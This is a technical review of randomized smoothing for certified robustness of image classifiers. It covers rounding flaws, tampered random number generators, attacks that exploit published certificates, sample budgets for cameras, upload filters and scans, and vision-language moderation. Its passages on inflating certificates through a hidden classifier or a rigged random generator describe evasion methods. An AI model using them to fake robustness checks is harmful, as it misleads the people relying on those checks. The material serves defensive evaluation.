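If x was produced by adding noise to a, the result almost always equals x, and class 1 gets nearly every vote. If x was produced by adding noise to 0, class 1 gets only 46% of the votes. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, a simple statistical bound gives a certified radius of 1.26 around a, and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 1.9. Yet the smoothed classifier returns the other class at 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

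The theorem fails here because its proof relies on overlap between the sets of noisy copies of the two images. After rounding, each colour value in a noisy copy can take only separate values, some of which can arise from one image but not the other. The mismatch is small for one colour value but grows with the number of values. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein find a second image that differs from it by at most two levels in each value. The chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is at most about 2 in 10 million.

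Voráček and Hein built a classifier that receives a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images they tried, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier in its network to pass a certification test on known images. Ordinary networks seem much less affected. On several networks trained by other researchers, certified accuracies from standard smoothing were within about one percentage point of those from a corrected procedure. Voráček and Hein caution that this similarity doesn't prove that the standard certificates are correct.

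Their corrected procedure avoids adding Gaussian noise in floating-point arithmetic.

1. It allows only whole colour levels in the noisy copies, with a range that extends below 0 and above 255.
2. It calculates the exact probability that Gaussian noise, rounded to the nearest level, would produce each value.
3. It draws the values with these probabilities, using random 64-bit integers.

The result is the same as adding perfect Gaussian noise and then rounding. The rounding counts as the first step of the base classifier, so the original theorem still applies. In the one-value example, the procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which does not reach the point at 0.

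This correction matters most for fast implementations that create the noisy copies in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are roughly 10,000 times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. The network can run at any precision. Voráček and Hein regard the certificates from integer-only smoothing as approximate, because the published method calculates the radius with the formula for continuous noise.

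Speed is the main difficulty. On a V100 server GPU, certifying an ImageNet photograph with 10,000 copies took 8.65 seconds with the standard method and 129 seconds with the corrected one. At the corrected method's rate, 100 copies would take 1.3 seconds, or about 39 video frames. Voráček and Hein attribute the slowness to the implementation, and code written for the graphics card would probably be much faster. They cut the 129 seconds to 8.67 by using the same noise for every image, but this is risky in a live system.

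Certificates that depend on a network's internal calculations are more sensitive to rounding inside the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) says that existing verifiers prove statements about an idealised full-precision network, not the one that runs. The order of operations can also change the result. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that parallel processing, including on graphics cards, makes results vary between runs. This variation doesn't invalidate randomized smoothing, because its theorem also covers base classifiers that behave randomly, as long as each answer is independent of earlier ones.

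Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to be very small. However, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports two exploitable bugs and a floating-point weakness in a published Lipschitz certifier. One bug let an attacker who chose the network's initial weights obtain certificates for images that were not robust.

### Tampered and reused random numbers

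Every smoothing certificate also depends on the quality of its random noise. Dahiya and colleagues showed how an attacker could inflate certified radii by tampering with the random number generator. They modified the default generator in the widely used Python library NumPy so that the noise was lopsided or too often close to zero. The network then classified the noisy copies more consistently than with true Gaussian noise.

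They tested the attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The strongest version made all the noise positive. It more than doubled the radius for 18% of the images on which the normal and manipulated procedures predicted the same class, and the largest increase was 81-fold. A subtler version that made only some of the negative values positive increased the radius by at least half for 9% of images.

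Such tampering is hard to detect. Three of the tests that NIST recommends for random number generators detected every attack when given a million bits, but the recommended minimum is 100 bits. The tests became effective against the two subtlest attacks only above 100,000 bits. In one attack, a sample of 5,000 numbers also passed a standard test for following a bell curve.

Dahiya and colleagues consider continuous testing impractical because the full set of NIST tests takes hours. A program could instead check the average and spread of its noise, which takes much less computation. With 100 copies of a photograph, each frame provides 15 million values, enough to reveal even a slight bias towards positive numbers. This check would miss some attacks, but none of the tests that Dahiya and colleagues tried reliably detected every attack either.

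The attacker needs access to the software or hardware that supplies the random numbers, which is a strong assumption. A more ordinary danger is a program that reuses its noise, either to save time or because it resets the generator to the same starting value for every frame.

Voráček and Hein point out that reusing noise across a test set keeps each certificate valid but makes the errors dependent. In a video stream, the limit of 108 false certificates an hour on average would still hold for images chosen without regard to the noise. But an unlucky set of noise samples could cause errors on many similar frames in a row, so waiting for three certificates would no longer provide the protection calculated above.

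If an attacker learns the stored noise, even the limit for a single image no longer holds. The certificate assumes that the noise is independent of the image, but the attacker can search for an image that produces the wrong votes on the copies made with that noise. This is probably easier with 100 copies than with 100,000, because the attacker has fewer votes to control. A live system should therefore draw fresh noise for every image and keep the state of its random number generator secret.

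### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may even weaken its security. They note that a certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. That image is an adversarial example only if the current prediction is correct. An image that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can also be certified, and the certificate then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable.

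In an extreme example, a classifier chooses the same class 75% of the time for every possible image. Every image gets a certificate, with a true radius of 0.67σ, but the answers are useless.

*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents an attack that produces wrong labels with strong certificates. The attack makes changes to an image that are large in ℓ2 distance but smooth enough to be inconspicuous, and searches for a version whose noisy copies consistently receive the same wrong label. The certificate for the altered image is valid, but the original image lies outside the certified radius.

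Mangal and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory conclusion, that an image that passes the check is not an adversarial example, because they assume that the attacker stays within ε. Cullen, Montague and colleagues make no such assumption about a deployed system. Both conclusions are correct under the assumptions behind them. In practice, the value of the check depends on whether attackers have a reason to keep their changes below ε, which the certificate cannot show.

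### What attackers gain from certificates

Certificates can also help attackers find small alterations that change a classifier's answer. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses them in two stages. While the classifier still gives the original answer, no change smaller than the certified radius can alter it, so the attack skips steps shorter than that. Once the answer has changed, every image within the certified radius of the current one also gets a wrong answer, so the attack can move back towards the original by almost that distance and still succeed. It repeats this second stage to make the alteration smaller.

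On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack's median successful alteration had a size of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, a standard attack, and took about a quarter of the time to find. On ImageNet, the median sizes were 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians include only successful attacks, so part of the difference may come from the new attack succeeding mainly on easier images.

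The attack doesn't break any certificates. The alterations it found were typically 56% larger than the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 127% larger on ImageNet. The paper recommends publishing only the predicted class. Withholding the radius isn't enough if the system publishes its vote shares, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them. A system that visibly falls back also reveals that the radius was below ε.

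### ℓ2 distance and physical attacks

Another objection is that ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of what real attackers do. Cullen, Montague and colleagues give a formula for how much protection a certificate in one distance measure provides in another. If an attacker may change every value in an image by up to the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of r covers changes of up to r/√d per value, where d is the number of values. For a photograph with 150,528 values and a radius of 0.5, the limit per value is a third of one colour level. Changing every value by one full level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, already gives a distance of 1.5.

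Physical attacks usually lie far outside the certified radius. A sticker that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 crop and changes each colour value there by 100 levels has an ℓ2 size of 34. Rotating an object or moving it slightly can also change many colour values, even though a person would barely notice.

Even for digital attacks, the settings that give the largest certificates may not provide the best practical defence. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) attacked smoothed classifiers using only their outputs. They found that the settings that give high certified robustness differ greatly from those that stop such attacks while preserving accuracy.

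### How defenders of certification can reply

Mangal and colleagues see robustness to small changes in ℓp distance (the family that includes ℓ2) as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails when an image changes imperceptibly is unlikely to be safe against larger changes. They also cite evidence that training for ℓp robustness can improve robustness to other changes, and note that similar methods can certify rotations by limiting the angle instead of the colour values. These are good reasons to study ℓ2 certificates, but an existing ℓ2 certificate still doesn't cover stickers or rotations.

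They also argue that nobody can write down a general definition of when two images look alike. A second network could measure the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. An ℓ2 ball is a crude substitute for such a definition, but it is precise enough for a proof.

The objection about published certificates is easier to answer, because a system can use its certificates without releasing them. Developers can also use the same attack to measure how much a classifier's actual radius might exceed its certified one.

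In 2023, Mangal and colleagues considered sampling too computationally demanding for live certification and recommended Lipschitz networks instead. An RTX 5090 can now classify 100 noisy photographs in about 17 ms, so this objection no longer holds for moderate radii.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, leaving the whole system less secure. This is their answer to the objection that partial protection is better than none. Their concern is mainly with how people interpret certificates, not with the mathematics, and they do not measure how often users are misled. An operator can reduce the risk by stating the distance measure, the value of ε and the permitted error rate with any claim of certified robustness.

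## In which settings is a reduced budget suitable?

A reduced budget is suitable when the application needs only a moderate radius, most images lie far from the decision boundary, and the system can respond safely when certification fails. A short calculation and one measurement are enough to check these conditions.

### Setting the budget

1. Choose ε, the largest ℓ2 change the system has to withstand, and the failure probability α.
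2. Multiply the throughput by the time available for each image, after subtracting overhead. The result is n, the number of copies the system can afford.
3. For each noise level, find the smallest number of votes out of n whose Clopper–Pearson bound reaches Φ(ε/σ). If even n unanimous votes fall short, rule out that noise level.
4. Classify n noisy copies of each of several thousand validation images and count how many images get the right class with enough votes. Keep the noise level with the highest share.
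5. Decide whether the fallback can handle the remaining images.

If the share is too low, the developer can repeat the fourth step on a few hundred images with 100,000 copies each. If the share rises a lot, the budget is too small, and a faster chip or network would help. If it barely changes, the developer needs a better classifier or a smaller ε.

The table applies the procedure to three cases. The first two use published throughputs for ResNet-50, reduced by 20% because a deadline limits the batch size. The third uses the estimated speed of a diffusion denoiser.

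| | Driving camera | Upload filter | Medical image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Jetson AGX Orin | H200 | RTX 5090 |
| Copies per second | 5,140 | 67,600 | 23 |
| Time per image | 23 ms | 20 ms | 60 s |
| Copies used | 100 | 1,000 | 1,300, plus 80 to choose the class |
| Change to withstand (ε) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Noise level (σ) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Failure probability (α) | 0.001, three frames in a row | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
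| Votes needed | 96 of 100 | 908 of 1,000 | 1,293 of 1,300 |

In the first two cases, the same copies choose the class and certify it, so the test runs at α/2. The shares of certified images below come from the published ImageNet accuracies. They only stand in for the shares on the real tasks, which a developer would have to measure.

### A driving camera

Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second, each frame contains one road sign, and the detector and other tasks take 10 ms. That leaves 23 ms per frame, enough for about 118 copies, so a budget of 100 allows for slow frames.

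The car acts on a sign only after certifying the same class in three frames in a row, which keeps the chance of a completely false result at about 1 in 10,000 per hour. If it relied on single frames with an hourly error limit of 0.001, it would need at least 108 unanimous votes for this radius, which is more than the budget allows.

At least 35% of the ImageNet images would get the right class and pass all three checks. A single check with 100,000 copies would certify about 46%, so most of the shortfall from 100% comes from the classifier. A sign classifier would probably do better because it has far fewer classes to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000.

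This budget suits sign reading because the car can fall back on map data when a sign fails the check. It covers only one or two signs per frame, because certifying a radius of 0.5 takes at least 44 copies of a sign, all classified the same way. If five signs share the frame, each gets only 20 copies.

### An upload filter

Suppose a website uses one GPU to screen 50 uploaded photographs a second and publishes those that a filter certifies as harmless. Each user might accept a delay of a second, but the GPU can spend only 20 ms on each image to keep up. Hostile users can try again as often as they like, so α has to be very small. With α = 10⁻⁹ and 4.3 million uploads a day, the filter would issue at most about 1.6 false certificates a year on average.

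To certify a radius of 1.0, all 1,000 votes would have to agree at a noise level of σ = 0.50, but 908 are enough at σ = 1.00. With the higher noise level, the filter would correctly certify at least 26% of the ImageNet images.

The GPU can handle this load, but human reviewers can't. If 74% of uploads failed the check, reviewers would receive 3.2 million images a day. Even if the filter certified 99% of uploads, they would receive 43,000 a day.

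A second round with more copies would correctly certify fewer than one in ten of the images that failed, because certified accuracy at this radius is only about 33% even with 100,000 copies. Halving both ε and σ would raise the correctly certified share to at least 37% without extra copies.

A quick first check saves much work only if it settles most images. If the first round uses 1,000 copies and the second 10,000, the average is 1,500 copies per image when 5% of images need the second round, but 8,400 when 74% do. The two rounds must also share the allowed error probability, α. The first round should reject clear failures as well as certify clear successes, as in the staged scheme of Horváth and colleagues.

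### A medical image

A hospital that has a minute for each scan does not need a reduced sample budget for an ordinary classifier. An RTX 5090 can run ResNet-50 on 100,000 noisy copies in about 17 seconds. If the scan has to stay at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the card can still process roughly 16,000 copies in a minute.

The hospital could instead use the time to run a slower but more accurate classifier. A diffusion denoiser allows only about 1,380 copies a minute, but that is enough to certify a radius of up to 2.3σ at α = 10⁻⁶. The hospital can also use the low noise level of 0.25, which preserves more accuracy than the 0.50 the driving camera needed. At 200 scans a day, it can expect at most one false certificate in about 14 years.

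A developer would need a denoiser trained on similar scans and should compare the share of scans certified under both options. A radiologist can simply read any scan that fails the check.

### Profiling a classifier before release

Small budgets are also useful when there is no deadline. Seferis and colleagues (2024) mainly have testing before deployment in mind. A developer picks images that represent the system's operating conditions, certifies each one and compares the radii with the acceptance criteria. With m images and n copies of each, this takes mn runs of the network, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the network changes.

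For a fixed amount of computation, using more images and fewer copies is often better. Certifying 500 images with 100,000 copies each takes 50 million runs, or about 2.4 hours on an RTX 5090. If the true certified share is 36%, the result has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Certifying 10,000 images with 100 copies each takes one million runs, or about three minutes, and the standard error is 0.5 points. The small budget gives a lower certified share, but that is the figure the developer needs if the product will also use 100 copies.

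### Reusing certificates after an update

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reduces the work of re-checking a network after a small change, typically conversion to lower precision or pruning, which removes the least important weights. After such a change, the old and new networks give the same answer on nearly every noisy copy of an image.

The method needs a record of the original certification, including the random seeds that produced the noise and the network's answer on each copy.

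1. Recreate some of the noisy copies from the stored seeds and run only the new network on them.
2. Count how often the new answer differs from the stored one, and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound ζ on the probability of a difference.
3. Subtract ζ from the old lower bound on p_A. The new certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ), with the old lower bound in place of p_A.

The subtraction is safe because the top class's probability falls by at most ζ, even if every difference takes a vote from that class. The two failure probabilities add up, so two bounds with a failure probability of 0.001 each give a certificate with a failure probability of 0.002.

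The method saves samples because it takes fewer of them to bound the probability of a rare event tightly than that of a common one. Suppose the old network gave the top class 90% of 100,000 votes, for a lower bound of 0.897. If the new network disagrees on 2 of 1,000 copies, the upper bound ζ on the disagreement rate is 0.011 and the new lower bound is 0.886, which gives a radius of 1.20σ. Certifying the new network from scratch with 1,000 copies would give about 1.13σ, and reaching 1.20σ would take about 4,100 copies.

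For very stable images, reusing the old lower bound has no advantage over ordinary sampling. Even with no disagreements in 1,000 copies, ζ is 0.007, as much as ordinary sampling would lose. Ugare and colleagues therefore use ordinary sampling when the old lower bound is above 0.99 or 0.995, depending on the dataset.

In the best result, reusing the original network's certification cut the time to certify an 8-bit ResNet-110 on 500 CIFAR-10 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71 for the same average radius, a speed-up of 4.1 times. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the speed-up was only 1.2 to 1.3 times. With 20% of its weights pruned, the ImageNet network sometimes took longer to certify this way than from scratch, because it disagreed with the original network too often. These figures leave out the time for certifying the original network.

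The stored record covers only particular images, so the method can't help certify a new camera frame faster. After several updates, a developer should compare each version with the original network, because comparing it with the previous version would add another ζ each time.

A similar trick works when the images stay the same but the classes change. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lets users define new classes by typing descriptions. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) store CLIP's internal representation of each noisy copy, so the program only has to compare these with the new descriptions when the classes change. On ImageNet this made certification 46 times faster. A version that replaces the stored data with a fitted Gaussian distribution was 137 times faster but has no guarantee, and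 some of its radii were slightly too large.

### Vision-language models

When a model takes a second or more to answer, processing 100,000 copies would take too long even without a tight deadline. These models also produce sentences instead of classes, so differently worded answers would count as votes for different classes. Seferis and colleagues (2025) solve this with an oracle, a second program that sorts the answers into a limited number of classes. They describe three uses.

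- In content moderation, as in the LLaVA experiments described earlier, the classes are harmful and harmless.
- In robotics, the classes are commands such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop", and a simple oracle corrects misspelled commands.
- For open questions, the oracle compares each answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote to any answer that means the same.

The oracle can make mistakes. If it mislabels a share e of the answers in each of two classes, the observed probability q of the top class is related to the true probability p by q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which gives

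p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

If the lower bound on q is 0.90 and e = 0.05, the lower bound on p is 0.944. Whenever q is above one half, p is at least as large as q. According to the paper, a developer who knows only that e is below one half can therefore safely use the lower bound on q as a lower bound on p.

That conclusion depends on the oracle making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless. The observed share of harmless answers is then 86%. The oracle's overall error rate is 6%, and putting that into the formula gives 91%, which is even further from the true share. Small changes to the image still can't change the majority of the oracle's labels, because the model and the oracle together form a base classifier and the smoothing theorem holds for any base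 classifier.

The LLaVA experiments ran on four A100 GPUs. Certification took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds with 100 and 38 seconds with 1,000. The first 50 copies add almost no delay because the GPUs process them in parallel. At σ = 0.5, 50 copies are enough to certify a radius of up to 0.57. On a busy service, other users' requests would fill the same batches, so the copies would reduce the number of people the service can handle.

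A budget of 50 to 100 copies seems reasonable for moderation because refusing to answer is a safe fallback. However, the certificate covers only changes to the image, so an attacker can still rewrite the text of the request. The vote determines only whether the answers are harmless, so the service still has to choose which one to show.

The paper includes no tests of robot commands. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 0.8 m in 1.6 seconds, so the method would suit slow robots that can stop when no command has a clear lead.

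### Certifying in advance and voting at run time

A developer can certify a large test set before release and then only take a vote on each new image. The certified accuracy describes images of that kind as a group, but the system doesn't determine whether a particular image is among the robust ones.

The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues classifies n noisy copies and compares the two most frequent classes. It returns the more frequent one if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, and abstains otherwise. They prove that it returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, it can return a class only with at least 11 copies. A vote of 18 to 2 is enough with 20 copies, and 67 to 33 is enough with 100. If other classes take the remaining 48 of the 100 votes, 40 to 12 is also enough.

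On ImageNet, the abstention rate was 12% with 100 copies of each image and 4% with 1,000. Abstaining at 100 copies reduced accuracy only slightly, because about two thirds of the images that received a prediction only with a larger budget were misclassified.

The abstention rule matters at small budgets. Suppose g's class has a probability of 0.55 and a rival has 0.45. With 20 copies, a majority vote picks the rival about one time in four. The prediction procedure picks the rival about once in 28,000 attempts and nearly always abstains.

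Voting can preserve more correct answers under attack than certifying each image. One example is the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.50, 100 copies and an attack of size 0.5. An image with a true radius of 1.0 keeps a vote share of at least 84% after the attack, so it almost always gets the 67 votes it needs. At least 37% of images have radii that large, while only about 28% are sure to pass a certificate check after such an attack. However, the operator can't tell from the vote which answers have this protection. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an image to a point where two classes are almost tied.

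### Do few copies help against actual attacks?

Maho and colleagues found in 2022 that smoothed classifiers resisted attacks better when they used fewer noisy copies of each image. They attacked ResNet-50 classifiers on 200 ImageNet images with three methods that use only the predicted class, allowing up to 2,000 queries per image. The changes needed to fool the classifiers were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii.

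All three methods search for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an image that keeps its class and one that doesn't. With few copies, the answers near the boundary are partly random, so the search often ends in the wrong place. The search works again with many copies because the answers become consistent.

This result gives no guarantee, because the attacks were not designed for random answers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, had already warned that attackers can average over the randomness. It notes that an example that fools the classifier under a moderate number of random draws often fools it under new draws too.

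*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can directly increase vulnerability to repeated attempts, and recommends avoiding it where possible. If an altered image fools a majority vote 5% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 attempts will succeed. A small budget is therefore a poor defence for a service that allows unlimited attempts, unless the system uses a strict abstention rule.

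A more recent test is favourable but provides little evidence about images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) classified network traffic by majority vote over 20 noisy copies of each input. Among inputs classified correctly without an attack, the share that remained correct under attack was always higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because certified accuracy also counts inputs that the classifier got wrong without any attack. The attacks were designed against a different model, so a direct attack would probably succeed more often.

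### Where a small budget doesn't work

Applications that need a large radius can't use a small budget. The 5,114 copies needed for a radius of 3σ would take the Jetson AGX Orin 0.8 seconds even at full throughput.

A small budget also leaves much of a classifier's robustness uncertified if many images have true radii close to the required radius. For example, an image with p_A = 0.90 has a true radius of 1.28σ. Certifying it at 1σ with 100 copies requires at least 96 votes, which it gets only about 2% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it needs at least 879 votes and gets them about 99% of the time.

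Some systems have no safe response when certification fails. A car that braked for every uncertified image would be dangerous on a motorway, and one that ignored those images might hit something. Using more copies reduces the number of uncertified images but can't eliminate them, so these systems need a second sensor or another independent check.

Small budgets also make very low error limits difficult to meet. If a camera running at 30 frames per second must keep the probability of a false certificate to at most one in a billion per hour, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.59σ, and 1,000 copies at most 1.86σ. With an error limit this low, a software fault or a flawed random number generator is probably a greater risk than an unlucky sample.

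### What standards and regulators require

Published descriptions of the EU's AI Act describe its robustness requirement in general terms and don't mention certificates for individual inputs. High-risk systems must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

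Technical standards are meant to explain how to comply, and the European Commission lists robustness and cybersecurity among their topics. Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, which covers accuracy and robustness, is still a draft, and DIN, the German standards body, lists it for January 2027. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, describes the requirements as high-level and applicable across sectors. A related cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards.

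EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the specifications cover technical robustness and adjust the requirements to a system's authority and its effect on safety. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules.

Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification for road vehicles, developers are expected to support their safety claims for AI components with an argument and evidence. Certified accuracy over a representative set of images could be part of that evidence, and developers can measure it before release without certifying at run time.
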